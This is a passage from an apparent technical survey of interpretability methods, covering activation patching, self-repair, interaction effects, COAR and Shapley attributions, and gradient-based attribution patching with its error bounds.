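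In a sensitivity test, Asiaee compared four values of p and three measures of disagreement. For p up to 0.2, estimated faithfulness was between 0.94 and 0.99 under all three measures, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At p = 0.5, the estimate was 0.674 under 0–1 loss and 0.578 under clipped KL divergence, and the intervals no longer overlapped. These estimates can all be correct because each value of p defines its own θ.

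A high score at a low p can be weak evidence of faithfulness. At p = 0.1, a network that kept 256 units at random still scored 0.954. Swapping so few units probably leaves most predictions unchanged, so the test mainly shows that the two models agree on ordinary images. At p = 0.5 the test is much harder to pass, but it mixes the activations of two images into combinations that perhaps no single image would produce. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

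In patching experiments, researchers often change only one component at a time. If head A feeds head B, patching A lets B recompute and patching B leaves A at its clean value, so neither run shows whether B would have the same effect after a change in A. Kadu and colleagues used pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models to estimate which interaction this design would be likely to miss. In 171 of 185 runs, that interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both outputs together. An interaction that is hard to see can still be small. They tested one in the IOI circuit by changing an S-Inhibition Head while holding the output of a Name Mover fixed. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size.

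### Activations the network never produces

One argument for copying activations from another input, repeated in *MIB*, is that each component then takes a value it could really have. But the combination of values may still never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for patching individual neurons. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching is certain to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the neurons' individual values.

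They also examined three common methods in language models: adding the average difference in activations between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned directions. In each case, the altered activations lay further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations did.

Many claims still hold despite such divergence if it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues give a small example of how it can mislead. A network has three hidden units and outputs A whenever their total activity is positive. On natural A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active, but never the third. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to one of the B inputs leaves the first two units inactive and activates the third. The network outputs A, as the experimenter predicted, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

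Researchers sometimes check how far patched activations are from normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on Gemma 3 changed the direction and length of activations by no more than they naturally vary between trials. This is good evidence that the interventions did not severely disrupt the model, but a small change can still activate an unusual pathway.

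Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which interventions had succeeded only because of them. They then tested whether distance from natural activations could distinguish these false successes from genuine ones. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false successes were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a pathway.

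Their alternative examines what happens after the intervention. They repeat the run while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

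In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a method that learns which direction to swap. When Liu and Chen barred it from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended heavily on such neurons. The test can't rule out the subtler problem of false successes in which neurons stay within their normal range, since it detected at most 2.6% of these when each planted neuron stayed within its range. For ordinary patching, the problem the objection describes has been shown to be possible, but there is little evidence so far that it happens often.

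The remedies so far mostly concern learned interventions. Grant and colleagues penalised the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, for planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. But when they prevented the method from using the genuine direction, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on those pathways.

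A plain swap of activations between two prompts has no learned part to penalise, but choosing prompts that differ less can help. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues proved that the interaction terms in a patching effect scale with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

### What a report has to state

Asiaee's checklist begins with the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score. "The IOI circuit is 87% faithful" omits all three. A fuller statement would be that GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates, keeps 87% of its mean logit difference when every head outside the circuit, at each token position, has its output replaced by its mean over similar sentences with three different names.

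A report has to state how many sentences each mean is computed from. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they used more. The report also has to state which prompts the researchers excluded. Liu and Chen, for example, kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1, so their rates do not cover the model's borderline decisions. If the intervention is random, the report has to give the probability of each swap and the source of the replacement values so that others can draw from the same distribution.

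## Estimating a component's effect by running the interventions

Once the score, prompts and replacement values are fixed, the most direct way to estimate a component's effect is to run the intervention on every prompt pair and average the results. For one attention head on IOI, the researcher makes the clean, corrupted and patched runs, subtracts the corrupted run's logit difference from the patched run's, and averages the results over all sentence pairs. Researchers call these averages exact, although they still have sampling error.

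The same clean and corrupted runs can be used for every component, but each component needs its own patched run. Testing m components on n pairs therefore takes n(m + 2) forward passes. With 100 pairs, that is 14,600 passes for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and about 3.7 million for its 36,864 neurons, so researchers often use attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation, instead.

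### The natural indirect effect

The average difference between the patched and corrupted runs estimates the natural indirect effect, which is the effect that a change of input has through one component. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined it along with the matching direct effect. To see how they differ, take the invented IOI example from earlier and add one more run, the clean sentence with the head at its corrupted value:

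| Sentence | Head at its corrupted value | Head at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Write Y(s, h) for the logit difference when the model reads sentence s and the head has its value from sentence h. Then, for this pair:

- The total effect is Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 7. The sentence changes and the head changes with it.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 4. Only the head changes.
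- The natural direct effect is Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 5. The sentence changes but the head doesn't.

The indirect and direct effects add up to 9, but the total effect is 7. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change replaces the clean sentence with the corrupted one while the head keeps its clean value. This lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5, a direct effect of −3, so the total effect is 4 − (−3) = 7.

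A second indirect effect is measured by corrupting the head in a clean run. This lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, an effect of 2 points instead of 4. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) calls the 4-point effect the pure indirect effect and the 2-point effect the total indirect effect. They differ whenever the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so denoising and noising experiments estimate different quantities. In their study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues were surprised that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total in such a non-linear model.

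### Ten prompts

Suppose a researcher measures one head's effect on ten IOI sentence pairs and gets these invented results, in logits:

| Sentence begins | Effects | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John" | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 |
| "When John and Mary" | −0.4, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.4 |

The overall mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.75. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 0.24, and the usual 95% interval for a small sample runs from −0.24 to 0.84. The researcher can't tell from this interval whether the head helps on average.

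The head affects the result on every sentence. The mean absolute effect is 0.70, and no single effect is close to the mean of 0.30. The mean also depends on the mix of sentences, and it would be zero if two sentences in seven began with "When Mary and John".

Sorting the sentences makes the estimate more precise as well as more informative. The standard deviation within each group is 0.16. If the researcher draws exactly half the sentences from each group instead of leaving the mix to chance, the standard error of the overall mean falls from 0.24 to 0.05. Without sorting, the same precision would require about 230 sentences.

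Some experiments draw the replacement values at random too, which adds a second source of scatter. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced each activation with its values on 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next. Averaging over replacements reduces this scatter but not the variation between prompts. A hundred prompts with 15 replacements each make 1,500 runs, but the standard error should be computed from the 100 per-prompt averages, because runs on the same prompt are not independent.

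### Self-repair

Removing a component often does less damage than its own contribution suggests, because later parts of the network change their output in a way that offsets the loss. This is called self-repair, and sampling more prompts doesn't remove its effect from the estimate.

To measure self-repair, researchers use the fact that each component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which the model rescales and converts into logits at the end. They can therefore calculate how much a head's output alone adds to the correct word's logit, which is called the head's direct effect. In Pearl's analysis, by contrast, the direct effect of a changed input is the effect that bypasses the head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits whose removal lowers the logit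 by only 0.2, with self-repair making up the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They disabled one layer at a time. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of the network at random during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused a similar effect they saw in the IOI circuit.

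Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for individual heads too, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The amount varied widely from word to word, even for the same head. Later components might restore very little on one word and more than the head's whole contribution on another.

Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The other 9.5 logits become 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They calculated this from per-word ratios limited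 to between 0 and 100%, on the 2% of words where each head contributed most, and they consider the figure rough.

They also found neurons that partly cancel a head's output in the normal model and have less to cancel when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3.

#### Evidence from 2026

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) shows that single ablations can be badly misleading on IOI. Removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

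In the normal model, a backup that does nothing until another head fails looks like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once with the Name Movers present and once without them, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two shared runs per prompt and two more for each candidate head. They scored the ranking by the probability that it places a known backup above another head, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the normal model. When they instead removed three other heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method had found backups for the Name Movers and not just heads that respond to any disturbance. The method works only if the researcher knows beforehand which components to remove.

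In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a decision that depends heavily on one or two neurons in each model. They set those neurons to a series of values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how much a later component contributed at each value. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution changed approximately linearly. For 52 of these, it moved in the opposite direction to those neurons' signal.

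On their account, such a component is a constant counterweight, and ablating it only removes that counterweight. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, since lines fitted at three settings predicted the contribution at two others with a median error of 9% of its range. The count of 52 is less informative about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity.

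Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how self-repair on IOI changes with model size in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the repair into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the name's logit, the net response of all other components, and rescaling. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, these parts contributed about 0.32, 0.51 and 0.14 logits, respectively. The first part fits the counterweight account, but the second could come from either backups or counterweights because it is a net total.

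They then compared how much six Pythia models repaired after each lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the correct name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model has less suppression to remove. McGrath and colleagues found that a model with billions of parameters can still repair a lot, though they disabled whole layers and tested factual recall.

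An exact ablation score correctly estimates the effect of removing a component, but it is a poor estimate of what the component contributes while the network is intact. Comparing ablation scores across models can therefore confuse a less important head with one whose removal is better repaired. Reporting the direct effect next to the ablation score would make the difference visible. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. Borderline components may still be misclassified, and on IOI the repair hid almost all of the Name Movers' contribution.

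### Interactions that single patches can miss

Self-repair is one way that components interact. Researchers often add up single-component effects to predict what several changes will do together, which works only if the components don't interact. It worked well when Vig and colleagues changed the attention patterns of all heads at once, as the effect differed from the sum of the single-head effects by at most 11.3%. But a researcher who has only patched one component at a time can't know whether the sum will be accurate.

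In November 2026, Kadu and colleagues worked out which interactions such an experiment can't detect. Suppose head A feeds head B, and let the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. If the connection is affine, B's output is b = ma + c whenever B can respond to A. A hypothesis about the mechanism is a function f(a, b) that predicts the logit difference.

Patching A moves the network along the line b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its clean value a₀, so the network moves along the line a = a₀. Now add this term to the hypothesis:

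(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

It is zero on both lines, so the true mechanism can include any multiple of it without changing any result of the experiment.

To measure how much goes undetected, Kadu and colleagues considered all polynomials of degree 3 or less. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them. The other 3, or 30.0% of the dimensions of this class, are invisible. For k components and degree d, the invisible share is

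1 − (1 + kd) / C(d + k, k)

where C(d + k, k) is the number of coefficients. With five components there are 56 coefficients and 16 detectable combinations, so the share rises to 71.4%. These are shares of the hypotheses a researcher might consider, and a real network need not contain any of the invisible interactions.

Real connections are also not exactly affine. In GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, every interaction in this class was in principle detectable with single patches, but often only weakly. Patching both components together usually made the interaction predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible. Visibility increased by nearly that factor for some randomly chosen interactions, but in 180 of the 185 runs it increased more for the predicted interaction than for 95% of the random ones.

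#### The four-point contrast

A direct test for an interaction is to measure B's effect twice, before and after changing A. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A set to u and B set to v, and let 0 stand for the clean value. Kadu and colleagues define the four-point contrast as

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Suppose that replacing B's output lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5 when A is clean, and from 3.0 to 2.1 when A has changed. B's effect goes from −1.0 to −0.9, so T = 0.1. If T is zero for every tested pair of values, changing A does not alter B's effect at those values. The test needs two extra runs for each pair, because B recomputes when A changes in ordinary patching, which therefore gives neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, 0).

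The 2.62% given earlier for IOI comes from this test, with an S-Inhibition Head as A and a Name Mover as B. The root mean square of T was 0.007 logits in the median run, but individual values could be much larger. Across runs, the largest T had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

The researchers registered their criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts. The interaction was small enough to pass in all eight sentence templates. They had also planned to compare these heads with control heads that have no known role in the task, but most of the controls' contrasts were too small to distinguish from rounding errors, so the comparison was inconclusive. Because their plan required every criterion to pass, they call the whole result exploratory.

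The small percentage means only that the two heads' effects on the answer are nearly additive once both outputs are fixed. The heads may interact more than this suggests, because S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to work by steering the Name Movers, and forcing the Name Mover's output blocks that route. The test also covers only pairs of heads, so its result is compatible with the strong joint effect that Gong and colleagues found for Name Movers and their backups.

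### Ablating random subsets

Testing every pair of components quickly takes too much compute, and testing every larger group is infeasible. One can instead ablate many randomly chosen components at once and estimate each one's average contribution from the results. The ablated subset is then the random intervention *I* in θ = E[Y(X, I)].

#### Regression on ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For one input, such as an image, they repeatedly choose a random 5% or 10% of the components, set their weights to zero, and record the model's output. They then fit a linear regression:

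output ≈ b + Σ wᵢ · (1 if component i is intact, 0 if ablated)

The weight wᵢ estimates roughly how much component i adds to the output when a random 5% or 10% of the network is missing. It therefore includes the average effect of the component's interactions with others, but does not identify the individual interactions.

The COAR experiments used 50,000 ablated runs per image for a network with 2,306 components, 100,000 for one with 22,720, and 200,000 for one with 82,944. These totals are between 2 and 22 times the number of runs needed to ablate each component once. Each set of fitted weights applies to a single image, so averaging over a population of inputs multiplies the number of runs again. In further tests, COAR still outperformed the alternatives with two to five times fewer runs.

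To check the weights, Shah and colleagues used them to predict the output for new random subsets. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs, as Shah and colleagues report it for three image classifiers:

| Network | Components | COAR | Sum of single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

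The comparison somewhat favours COAR, because it was tested on the same kind of subset it learned from. When the test subsets for ResNet-50 grew from 5% to 10% of the components, COAR's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48, though the correlation for single ablations fell further, to 0.10. A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear function of the predictions explains about 42% of the variation in the output. The rest could come from interactions or from errors in the weights, and the correlation can't separate the two. It also doesn't bound the error in any individual weight, so it is better evidence for the set of weights as a whole than for a claim about one component.

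#### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to image classifiers, with the filters of the network as players and its accuracy as the reward. Imagine adding the filters to an empty network in random order. A filter's Shapley value is the average change in performance at the moment it joins:

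φᵢ = E[V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Here S is the set of filters that come before i in the random order, and V of a set is the network's performance when only the filters in that set work normally and every other filter's output is fixed at its mean. The values of all filters add up to the full network's performance minus its performance with every filter fixed at its mean.

COAR and the Shapley value differ in how much of the network is missing when a component's contribution counts. Take two heads, and suppose the output is 1 if the model gets the answer right and 0 otherwise. The methods would give each head these scores:

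| Method | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head, other intact | 0 | 1 |
| Regression, each head ablated 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restore one head, other ablated | 1 | 0 |

COAR stays close to ordinary ablation because the other head is nearly always intact, so it would give a low score to a head that has a good backup. The Shapley value gives such a head credit, but it can't distinguish a redundant pair from an indispensable one. It also gives equal weight to networks of every size, including those missing most of their filters, which behave very differently from the network a researcher wants to explain.

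An exact calculation would need every possible subset, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders. Plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter on a network with 2,976 filters. They reduce this in two ways:

- **Truncation.** They remove filters from the full network one by one and stop once its performance falls below a threshold. Filters later in the order count as contributing zero. This saves nearly a factor of ten.
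- **Adaptive sampling.** They look only for the 100 most important filters. After each order, they calculate a confidence interval for every filter and continue sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. Sampling stops when no such filters remain. Most filters then need fewer than 10,000 samples.

Problems of this kind, in which an algorithm decides where to sample next, are called multi-armed bandits. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same approach for networks that learn one task after another.

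The adaptive method's values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. In a larger network, Inception-v3, removing the 20 highest-ranked of 17,216 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

Ghorbani and Zou set their method's failure probability to 5%, whereas COAR has no stated error rate. The 5% is the probability of choosing the wrong top filters because of sampling error, with a small tolerance for near-ties. It excludes the bias from truncation, which replaces small contributions with zero. The algorithm checks its confidence intervals after every random order, so the 5% holds only if the intervals allow for repeated checks.

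## Estimating effects from gradients, and bounding the error

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once from the derivatives of the score. Nanda introduced it under this name in 2022. Suppose a component has activation a in the run that a researcher wants to patch, the patch would change it to a + δ, and Y(a) is the resulting score, such as the logit difference. The exact effect is Y(a + δ) − Y(a). Close to any point, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so Taylor's theorem gives the first-order estimate

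Y(a + δ) − Y(a) ≈ ∇Y(a) · δ

The estimate multiplies each derivative in the gradient ∇Y(a) by the change in the corresponding number of the activation and adds up the products.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, finds the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Each prompt pair therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. For the neurons of GPT-2 small and 100 pairs, that is 200 forward and 100 backward passes instead of about 3.7 million forward passes. The saving grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

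### Where a straight line fails

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and converts the matches into attention weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a depends on how well that key matches the query. Suppose the logit difference is four times this weight, and a is 5 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted value of a lowers the weight from 0.993 to 0.269, so the exact effect on the logit difference is −2.90.

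At a = 5 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.027. Multiplying by the change of −6 gives an estimate of −0.16, which is 18 times too small. If the researcher starts from the corrupted run instead, the slope is 0.79 and the estimate is 4.72, while the exact effect is 2.90. The same head can therefore look unimportant or more important than it is, depending on where the researcher takes the gradient.

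The error also depends on the choice of component, for a similar reason. The exact effect of patching a neuron is the same just before and just after its activation function, but a gradient estimate taken before the function approximates that function by a straight line. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the median error in Pythia-410M was 35% before the function and 4% after it.

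### Edges, and gradients along a path

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(change in u's output) · (gradient of Y with respect to v's input)

The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so the same forward and backward passes supply both factors for every edge. Each edge then requires only one dot product.

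EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the dependence on a single slope. It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps and takes the gradient at each. Write aₖ for an activation on the edge after k steps and gₖ for the derivative of Y with respect to it. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, slightly simplified, three ways of scoring the edge are:

- EAP: g₀ (a_K − a₀)
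- EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_K₋₁) / K
- CEAP: g₀ (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ (a₂ − a₁) + … + g_K₋₁ (a_K − a_K₋₁)

An edge that carries several numbers gets the sum of their scores. Wu and colleagues proposed conductance-based EAP (CEAP) in June 2026. CEAP weights each gradient by the activation's change in that step, whereas EAP-IG weights all gradients equally, even though an activation may change a lot in one step and barely at all in the next.

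The difference can reverse a ranking. In their counterexample, the output is the sum of two branches, and the input x moves from 0 to 3. The first branch behaves as follows:

| Step | Change in the activation | Gradient | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

CEAP scores this branch 2/3, its true contribution. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The second branch contributes 1 at a constant rate, and both methods score it 1. EAP-IG therefore wrongly ranks this branch above the second.

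Wu and colleagues prove that conductance, the limit of the CEAP formula as the step size goes to zero, always ranks such branches correctly. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per branch, then one branch has a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it changes the output more. They call this property additive order preservation. It holds because adding up a function's slope times each small change in its input gives the function's total change.

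The theorem does not cover components that interact. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, a and b, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Restoring either one in the corrupted run has an effect of 0, and corrupting either one in the clean run has an effect of −1. EAP-IG and CEAP give each a score close to 1/2 because they move both activations together. Zhang and Wang point out more generally that EAP-IG measures a different quantity from single-component patching, so extra steps don't bring its scores closer to the exact patching effects. In practice, CEAP's circuits were more stable than EAP-IG's under resampling but not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues attribute this to patching everything outside the circuit, which makes the activations follow different paths from those used to compute the scores.

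### Two causes of missed components

Many researchers use attribution patching as a first screen, then run exact patching on the components with the largest estimated effects. This second step exposes overestimates, but it misses important components whose estimates are tiny, because those are never patched exactly. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such misses in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and developed a corrected method, AtP\*, to address them.

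One cause is saturated attention, as in the example above. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, the weight changes by −0.724 and the logit difference is exactly four times the weight, so the corrected estimate is −2.90. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

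The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99 instead of −0.90, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The fix, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through each of the model's L layers in turn, computes the estimate each time, adds up the absolute values and divides by L − 1. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10, which equals the true effect only because of the numbers chosen for this example. GradDrop is meant to move components like this neuron up the ranking, and it requires up to L extra backward passes.

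The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Of the three missed neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most on a prompt about cities and countries, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which is consistent with cancellation because it tends to depend on the prompt.

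Their gradient-based scores average absolute effects. For the head with ten invented effects in the previous section, the average absolute effect is 0.70, while the mean effect is 0.30. Averaging absolute effects is sensible for screening because it keeps components whose effects change sign, but it estimates a different quantity from θ.

### A bound on what the screen missed

To check whether AtP\* overlooked anything large, Kramár and colleagues use exact patches of random groups of components. The procedure has five steps:

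1. Rank the components with AtP\* and set aside the top ones, 1,024 in their experiments.
2. Draw a prompt pair at random, include each remaining component with a small probability p, such as 1%, and patch all the included ones together. Record the effect and repeat many times.
3. For each component, subtract the mean effect of the groups without it from the mean effect of the groups with it. The difference, d, estimates the component's own effect.
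4. Choose a threshold τ and test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least τ in size. The test statistic is (τ − |d|)/s, where s is the standard error of d. A large value is evidence against the hypothesis.
5. Take the largest p-value among all the components, and find the lowest τ for which it is still below, say, 1%. This τ is a 99% upper bound on the average effect of any missed component.

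For example, suppose a component was in 100 of 10,000 groups, d is 0.02, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 both with and without the component. Then s is 0.020 and the bound for this component is about 0.07. If no other component has a higher bound, 0.07 applies to them all. Testing thousands of components doesn't require a stricter p-value, because the bound can be too low only if the test fails for the component with the largest true effect.

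The 99% assumes that the differences are roughly normal and that components don't interact. If pairs of components interact, d has a bias of p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. With p = 1%, 10,000 other components and an average interaction of only 0.001, the bias is 0.1, which is larger than the bound in the example. More groups would shrink s but leave this bias unchanged. A smaller p reduces the bias, but then each component appears in fewer groups. Self-repair is an interaction of this kind, so the bound should be read as assuming that effects nearly add up.

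### The error of a single estimate

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang derived an expression for the error itself. Taylor's theorem gives the difference between the exact effect and the first-order estimate as

½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation, so the first term measures how the score curves in the direction of the patch. Φ(δ) is the remainder. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the line from a to a + δ, then

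|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

For neurons, the curvature comes mostly from later parts of the network. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. This limits how much a local correction can help. When neurons in Pythia-410M were patched before the activation function, a reimplementation of AtP\* reduced the error only from 35.2% to 33.8%, while adding the network's curvature term reduced it to 11.7%.

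Computing that term doesn't require the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second pass differentiates the single number g · δ, which gives the vector Hδ. The dot product of δ and this vector is δᵀHδ. The corrected estimate adds half of it to the original one. The same quantity also provides a warning, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

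A score near 1 means the curvature term is about as large as the estimate. On 3,600 components in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The threshold is acceptable for deciding where to use more computation, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular estimate is bad.

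#### Taking several steps

When δ is large, the curvature at the starting point can be a poor guide to the rest of the path, and the correction can make things worse. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the corrected formula to each. A step has length ‖δ‖/K, so its remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), and the K remainders together are at most

L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

Five steps reduce this bound to a twenty-fifth of its one-step value. The attention example shows why several steps can be necessary:

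| Estimate | From 5 to −1 | From −1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −2.90 | 2.90 |
| First-order | −0.16 | 4.72 |
| One correction | −0.63 | 11.26 |
| Six corrected steps | −2.95 | 2.97 |

Real models show the same pattern. The next table gives the mean error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The last column is for a method that averages gradients over ten points while moving only the head being estimated. Unlike EAP-IG, this method approaches the head's exact effect as the number of points grows.

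| Model and task | First-order | One correction | Five steps | Gradients at ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |

The correction also recovered a head that attribution patching had missed in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching put 19 of the 20 most important heads for IOI in its own top 20. It ranked the other, which detects repeated words, 27th, although that head was 7th by exact effect. The correction moved it to 12th.

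The results for Pythia-410M and Gemma-2-2B are harder to explain, because both multi-step methods should converge to the exact effect and nearly agree with each other, yet remain far from the measured values. Using 35 points instead of ten on Pythia-410M did not help. Most of the remaining error there probably has a cause other than the number of steps.

#### What the 82% and 95% mean

The bound on the remainder always holds if L₃ is correct, but nobody knows L₃ for a real network. Zhang and Wang estimated it from how much the Hessian changed between three points on the path, in one direction only. This can miss larger changes, so the estimate is a lower limit on L₃, and the bound calculated from it can be too small. The calculated bound was at least as large as the actual error after one correction for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

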